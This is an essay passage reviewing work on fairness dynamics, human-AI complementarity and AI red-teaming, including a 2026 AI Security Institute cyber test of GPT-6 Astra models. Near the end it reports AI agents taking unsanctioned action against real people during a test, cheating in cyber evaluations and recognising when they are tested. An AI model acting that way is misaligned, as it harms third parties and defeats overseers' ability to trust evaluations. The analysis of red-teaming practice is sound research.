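People who don't have to choose from a list of fairness measures sometimes want something that isn't on it. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 people without AI expertise assessed a credit-rating system. Some wanted it to satisfy two measures at once, and others wanted to combine parts of several measures into a new one. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo (2026) had 18 people write their own criteria, which covered how the system reached its decisions as well as who got credit. Both studies are too small to show how common such views are, but a method that matches each person to one of four formulas can't detect them.

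### When people copy those who do well

People also change their behaviour in response to algorithms. A student who learns that a school admits applicants with high predicted grades may study more or change courses. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019) models what happens if people copy someone who received a better prediction.

In their model, changing a feature such as study time takes effort. Following Roemer, they measure that effort by how many percentiles a person must climb within their own group. Suppose studying five hours a week instead of two would raise a student's prediction by 0.5. Two hours is the 30th percentile for both girls and boys, but five hours is the 60th percentile for girls and the 90th for boys. The change takes a girl 0.3 units of effort and a boy 0.6, so she gains 0.2 overall and makes the change, while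 he would lose 0.1 and doesn't.

Effort unfairness is a gap between groups in how hard it is to get a better prediction. Heidari and colleagues define it in three ways, and in each case compare the average for one group with the average for the other:

- the largest improvement people can get with a fixed amount of effort
- the least effort people need for a fixed improvement
- the largest improvement people can get after subtracting the effort it takes.

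The first two definitions depend on where the amount is fixed. Under the second, the same linear model could look unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair. The third avoids this problem, but it subtracts a change in rank from a change in predicted grade, and the two have no natural common unit. Heidari and colleagues give every feature a weight of 1 for simplicity, but a different weight could change who copies whom.

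Two models with nearly equal errors can differ greatly in effort unfairness. The paper compares two models that predict students' grades, both wrong by about two points on average on a 20-point scale. One uses only features that students can change. The other also uses features such as their parents' education, and gives study time about a quarter of the weight that the first does, so extra study raises a student's predicted grade much less. On the third definition, effort unfairness is 0.043 for the first model and 0.532 for the second.

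One round of the copying model works as follows:

1. A model predicts everyone's grade.
2. For each student, the simulation goes through the others in the data and finds the one whose features would bring the largest gain after subtracting effort. Gender can't change, so students copy only people of their own gender.
3. The student adopts those features if the gain is positive and otherwise stays the same.
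4. The simulation compares the groups before and after the change.

The comparison uses measures of feature segregation, or how far apart the groups are in their qualifications. Heidari and colleagues adapted these measures from research on segregated neighbourhoods, replacing distance between homes with similarity between people. Clustering, for example, is high when the people most similar to a girl are mainly other girls. Evenness depends on whether girls and boys are distributed in similar proportions around the profiles that people copy.

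They ran the simulation on records of 649 students at two Portuguese schools, using a neural network, a linear model and a decision tree. Segregation rose in some cases and fell in others. They then trained linear models with the welfare floor from Heidari's 2018 paper. Evenness hardly changed. A low floor reduced clustering considerably, but a higher one left the students more clustered than at the start.

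Their explanation is that a fairness constraint has two opposing effects. Girls who get a better prediction without changing anything have less reason to change, but they also become role models for other girls. Economists have made both arguments about affirmative action. Either effect can occur only if the constraint raises some predictions more than others. If it added the same amount to everyone's prediction, as the welfare floor does when a linear model fits perfectly, the gain from copying anyone would stay the same.

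These results depend heavily on the assumption that people who copy someone's features also get that person's results. One linear model in the paper predicts lower grades for students in a romantic relationship. Ending the relationship would raise a student's predicted grade, but it might not improve their Portuguese. The simulation also runs for only one round, and Heidari and colleagues say experiments with people should test whether anyone behaves this way. The simulation shows that a constraint that narrows one gap now could widen another later, but it can't predict when that will happen in a real school.

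*Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) examines how a society should allocate a limited number of opportunities, such as college places, over many generations. Suppose a disadvantaged candidate has a 48% chance of succeeding and an advantaged one has a 50% chance. A society that cared only about the current generation would choose the advantaged candidate. But if the disadvantaged candidate succeeds, that person's children start out advantaged and are more likely to succeed, so a society that wants the most successes over time may do better to choose the disadvantaged candidate. This would be a form of class-based affirmative action, even if the society didn't value equality for its own sake. The preference for disadvantaged candidates can last indefinitely when opportunities are plentiful, the head start from high status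 is small and society cares enough about later generations. In other cases it ends once the disadvantaged group has shrunk to a certain size. The model assumes that ability has the same distribution in both groups and that the size of the head start never changes. It shows that the same policy can serve both fairness and efficiency, but a college couldn't use it to set an admissions threshold without first estimating quantities such as the size of the head start.

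### When a person and an AI system decide better together

In many settings an algorithm only advises, and a doctor or judge decides. The hope is for human–AI complementarity, in which the two together do better than either alone. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, a paper Heidari co-wrote, argue that researchers often expect this without saying where the gain would come from. They list the possible sources under four headings:

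- **The task.** The two may be pursuing different goals. One hospital algorithm predicted what patients would cost as a stand-in for how much care they needed, which led to worse decisions for Black patients.
- **The input.** A doctor can see how ill a patient looks, while a model may have learned from far more cases than any doctor will meet.
- **The processing.** People reason about causes and can learn from a few examples. Models are better at finding statistical patterns in large datasets.
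- **The output.** A model gives the same answer to the same case every time, and people often don't. But a person screening reports of child abuse can phone someone for more information, when the model can only recommend investigating or not.

Rastogi and colleagues combine the person's and the machine's judgements in a weighted average. The weights add up to 1 and can differ from case to case. The combination shows complementarity if it scores better than either the person or the machine alone.

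Suppose a house will sell for $300,000. If a valuer estimates $280,000 and a model predicts $320,000, their average is exactly right. If the valuer estimates $310,000 instead, it is best to ignore the model, because any blend would be less accurate than the valuer's estimate alone. Combining human and model judgements can therefore help either by blending estimates that err in opposite directions or by sending each case to whichever is better at it. Rastogi and colleagues measure the first by how close the weights on the human and the model are within each case, and the second by how much those weights vary between cases.

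In their simulations, a person and a machine each predicted a number from ten features, some of which only one of them could see. Blending their predictions mattered most when they shared few features, and choosing between them mattered more as the overlap grew. When the two instead had different attitudes to risk, it was usually best to leave each case to one of them. The combination beat both the person and the machine, but the researchers chose the best weights on the same cases they used to score it, so it was almost certain to do at least as well as either. They acknowledge that their joint decider is an ideal and that a real person would do worse.

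Real people do a good deal worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks, and the results varied widely between studies. But the researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, had found the same pattern in an almost entirely separate set of experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

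A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor in 80. In 8 cases the doctor is right and the AI is wrong, and in 18 the AI is right and the doctor is wrong. If the doctor overrules the AI in 4 of the 8 and in 6 of the 18, together they get 88 cases right. They would beat the AI only if the doctor corrected more of its mistakes than he or she added.

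Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, develop this reasoning into formal conditions and apply them to seven clinical case studies. They describe a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting the mistakes of an AI that is much better than they are. They also criticise earlier theories that give the person and the machine fixed weights, because a good doctor trusts the AI more in some cases than in others. Rastogi and colleagues avoid that criticism by letting the weights vary, but their framework doesn't explain how the doctor would know when to trust the AI more.

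How well people and AI perform together seems to depend heavily on which is better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2024 meta-analysis found that human-AI combinations outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger alone, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. As AI improves, it will be the stronger of the two on more tasks.

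The experiments may also understate what people can do. Rastogi and colleagues had complained that many studies use untrained crowdworkers or withhold information that a real expert would have, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that studies that divided a task between the person and the AI had better results, although they warn that this comparison can't establish cause. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The person and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the AI explained its advice and participants also found out whether their decisions had been right, but tended to fall short when participants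 got explanations without that feedback.

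## What the review of AI red-teaming found, and what it means for policy

Many governments have turned to red-teaming to find out what harm an AI system could do. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, mentions red-teaming eight times. It defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually by dedicated teams who act as adversaries. These flaws include discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour.

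In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha, Heidari and two colleagues found this definition too vague to build rules on. It leaves open which harms a red team should look for, who should take part besides the developer, what resources they need and what should happen to the results. To find out what companies and researchers were calling red-teaming, they reviewed six public exercises, 104 research papers and the comments NIST received when it asked for advice on carrying out the order. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so part of the review's criticism applies to a policy that no longer exists, but companies and governments still red-team AI systems.

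### Six public exercises

The six cases were Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and an event at the hacker convention DEF CON where members of the public attacked various models. Some red teams were handpicked experts in fields such as law or national security. Others were crowds of paid workers or convention-goers, and some were language models.

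In two cases the whole red-teaming exercise lasted six or seven months before release. Each crowdworker had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and people at the live event could do only one task. These time limits affected what people looked for. Some crowdworkers kept going back to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, which can leave harms that are harder to trigger untested. Experts had fewer limits, and some could use a version of the model without its safety guardrails.

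In three of the six cases, the developer published examples of harmful output. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise, while OpenAI and DeepMind published only a selection. Anthropic withheld the details of its national security tests, which it considered too sensitive to share. That concern is reasonable, but it hardly applies to costs, which none of the six reports gave in full. Without cost figures, an outside group can't tell whether it could afford to run a similar test.

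Every exercise found problems, and none ended in a decision not to release the model. Releasing a model may be the right decision if the developer fixes what its red team finds, but the reports often gave too little detail about the fixes for anyone to judge them. The sample may also be skewed, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for reports and news stories, and a company that drops a model after a bad result has little reason to publicise it. They suggest another explanation, that a company's own staff have a conflict of interest when they consider recommending against release, while outsiders may make that recommendation but usually can't enforce it.

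### What researchers test for

Feffer and colleagues recorded how the team behind each of the 104 research papers looked for failures and what kind of harm it had in mind. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about how to define it or how serious it is, as with hate speech. A "consentive" risk is one they think everyone would recognise as harmful in any context, such as leaking private information.

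| How researchers looked for failures | Dissentive | Consentive | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote and judged the tests | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| People used AI to help generate or judge tests | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| A program kept altering an input until the model failed | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| An attack aimed at one part of the system, such as its training data | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
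| **Total** | **69** | **19** | **14** | **2** | **104** |

Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers have put too much effort into disputed harms, drawing it away from undisputed ones. They add that trying to prevent disputed harms can make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about buying a can of Coke.

The split between the two kinds of harm is open to dispute. Feffer and colleagues class bomb-making instructions as dissentive, partly because similar information is in Wikipedia and popular fiction. They class material for phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, as consentive. Yet many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails as training, and security teachers need examples of vulnerable code. Disagreement about how to define a harm also doesn't make the harm less serious. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum.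 Their count is a useful record of what researchers studied, but it can't show that those researchers studied the wrong things.

The search method also exaggerates how loosely researchers use the term "red-teaming". Feffer and colleagues write that researchers had described all these approaches as red-teaming. But their own search also covered "jailbreak", which means getting a model past its safety training, and their review included benchmarks for hate speech. Differences between red-teaming and related research don't show that red-teaming is poorly defined.

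The review's point about attackers is stronger. Some papers assumed that an attacker could only type prompts into a model. Others assumed that the attacker could tamper with its training data or had a lot of computing power. Two teams could test the same model under these different assumptions and reach opposite conclusions about its safety, so each team needs to state and defend its assumptions.

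It was also often unclear what happened after researchers reported a weakness. In one of the few cases with a visible response, a team found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI, and published the finding 90 days later. OpenAI changed the system and its terms of use only after publication. Ninety days is a customary waiting period in computer security, so the delay alone doesn't show neglect. Feffer and colleagues complain that there was no agreed procedure for such cases and that most of the other weaknesses remained.

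### Companies and civil society on outside testers

NIST's request for comments, published in December 2023, drew replies from individuals, companies, universities and civil society groups. Even companies experienced in red-teaming wanted clearer guidance. Google complained that people used the term as a "catch-all" for many kinds of safety testing. OpenAI and Mozilla, among others, wanted separate guidance on testing a model by itself and testing the whole product, including its interface and data. OpenAI said it red-teamed ChatGPT again when the interface changed, even if the underlying model had not.

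Companies and civil society groups disagreed about how much to involve outsiders in red-teaming. Google wanted external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible". It also thought companies needn't publish most weaknesses unless users had to act on them or someone had already exploited them and harmed users. Intel preferred to start with technical specialists and professional red-teamers, and bring in other experts as needed. Civil society groups wanted outsiders involved throughout. Mozilla asked for independent testing and for tools to help outside teams do it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted red teams to include people representative of a system's expected users.

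Feffer and colleagues accuse the companies of deflecting responsibility. Google's position is defensible because announcing a weakness before fixing it can help attackers. But Google didn't explain how anyone would decide whether external testing was feasible, and a company that decides this for itself can always refuse. The review illustrates the two sides with selected comments but doesn't count how many people took each, so it can't show how common either view was.

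### When red-teaming becomes security theater

Feffer and colleagues write that presenting red-teaming, as public documents define it, as an answer to every possible risk "verge[s] on security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They do see value in the practice. In all six cases, they write, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and they accept that companies may use it effectively in private. But attacking a model won't reveal how much it harms the environment, for example, or what happens when many organisations rely on the same system. They want audits and impact assessments as well.

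There is good evidence that public red-teaming was poorly defined and unevenly reported, but less evidence that anyone treated it as a cure-all. In all six cases, the developers had also evaluated their models in other ways, such as measuring toxicity or factual accuracy. That criticism fits how politicians and companies talked about red-teaming better than how developers used it.

### The question bank

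As a starting point for better practice, Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions for red teams to answer at three stages.

- **Before the test:** Which version of the system will the team test, and what safeguards does it have? What is the threat model? How much risk is acceptable, and what would count as success? Who is on the team, and what blind spots might they share?
- **During the test:** How much time and computing power does the team have, and do its resources resemble a real attacker's? What instructions, tools and access do its members get?
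- **After the test:** Who can read the results, and why would anyone withhold or delay them? What did the exercise cost? Who will fix the problems, and how will anyone know that the fixes work?

They also want every public report to cover at least the resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the system went through.

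These recommendations belong to all five authors, though Heidari's own brief remarks on the NIST workshop and on chatbot regulation are compatible with them.

Nobody had tried the question bank on a real exercise when the paper came out, and its authors call it the start of a conversation. It has no pass mark, so a company could complete it by truthfully answering that its team had two hours, no outside members and no plan for fixing the problems it found. Readers would at least learn how weak the test was. A regulator that wanted more than disclosure would have to decide which answers were acceptable. Feffer and colleagues leave such a scoring guide to later research.

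Scoring also has risks. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, apply to AI governance the old observation that people judged by a metric start working to improve the metric and may neglect what it was supposed to measure. A company that earns credit for the size or diversity of its red team may recruit more people without giving them enough time to find anything.

### Later work on red-teaming

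The review relied on public documents, so an account from inside a company is a useful check. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft provided one in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They advise testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it, which amounts to choosing a threat model. They also report that simple attacks often work and that automation helps but can't replace human judgement. They disagree in part with Feffer and colleagues about how structured red-teaming should be. They argue that red-teaming differs from benchmarking because it can turn up kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet, which a tightly specified exercise might miss.

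Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think the field has focused too much on flaws in individual models. They want teams to also examine the whole system, from the decision to build it to its retirement, including how it interacts with users and institutions. This goes further than the comments to NIST about testing whole products, because a red team could then question whether anyone should build the product.

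The question bank covers who is on the team but not how the work affects them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) draws attention to the labour involved and its psychological effects. People who spend their days trying to make a model produce abuse or violent images may find the work distressing, as social media moderators can.

*Experimental Publics*, a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes instrumental feedback from the public, which developers can use to improve a system, from deliberative feedback, in which people discuss how to govern it. Someone with a single task at a public event such as DEF CON can help find a fault but has little chance to argue about what should count as a fault.

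The review's findings do not mean that regulators have a better method ready. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) criticises the use of fixed benchmarks, which were designed for research, in decisions about releasing, marketing and buying AI.

### Trying the questions on a 2026 test

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a test that shows how the question bank works in practice. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security, to find out whether AI models could break in without human help. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as having no deliberately planted way in. The models were attacking a network, so someone who takes red-teaming to mean attacking a model's defences might not count this test as an example. The 2023 executive order's definition is broad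 enough to include the test because it covers risks from misuse.

The answers below come from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the institute test? | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with their cyber safeguards off |
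| What was the threat? | A model that breaks into a well-protected company network by itself |
| Were conditions realistic? | Only partly: no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start |
| What did it cost? | A median of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 |
| What happened? | Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, including all 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra, and Sol never did |

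This is much more informative than most of the reports Feffer and colleagues found. The threat is specific, an older model provides a comparison, and the institute disclosed its costs and a mistake it made. The first answer matters most to anyone reading the headlines, because with the safeguards off, the test measured what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

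The developer's own risk ratings bear on the question about acceptable risk. OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. The institute thinks its result supports this rating for both Astra models. The result comes from a single simulated network with no defenders, so it can support the rating but couldn't establish it alone.

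Other tests help, so Feffer and colleagues want reports to mention them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none in the top category. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for a model. Even so, a reader who knew only the Zero Energy result could easily overestimate how reliably the model breaks into well-protected systems.

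SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI said the rating required extra safeguards before release. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get past its cyber restrictions, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, so this only illustrates why a refusal rate alone doesn't show that the problem is fixed. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

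The question bank is also out of date here. Feffer and colleagues were writing mainly about models that produced text or images, and the bank contains no question about whether a test could itself cause harm. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes a routine cyber test in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and Gasser et al. point to evidence that models can recognise when they are being evaluated. A version of the bank for AI agents would need questions about whether the system could reach anything outside the test, whether it cheated and whether it could tell that it was being tested.

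### Outside auditors

On December 3, 2026, two days after the institute published its results, the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters named them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They also agreed to set up internal safety teams. The commitments are voluntary, but they would provide some of the independent scrutiny that civil society groups had asked NIST for.

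Auditing and red-teaming are different jobs. An auditor could check that a red-team report covers the four items and that the developer made the fixes it promised, without attacking the system. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from computer security researchers that people may share less about a system's weaknesses if they think of red-teaming as an audit. Companies may need to keep the two apart so that staff can talk freely to a red team. Companies may also have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those auditors should check, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
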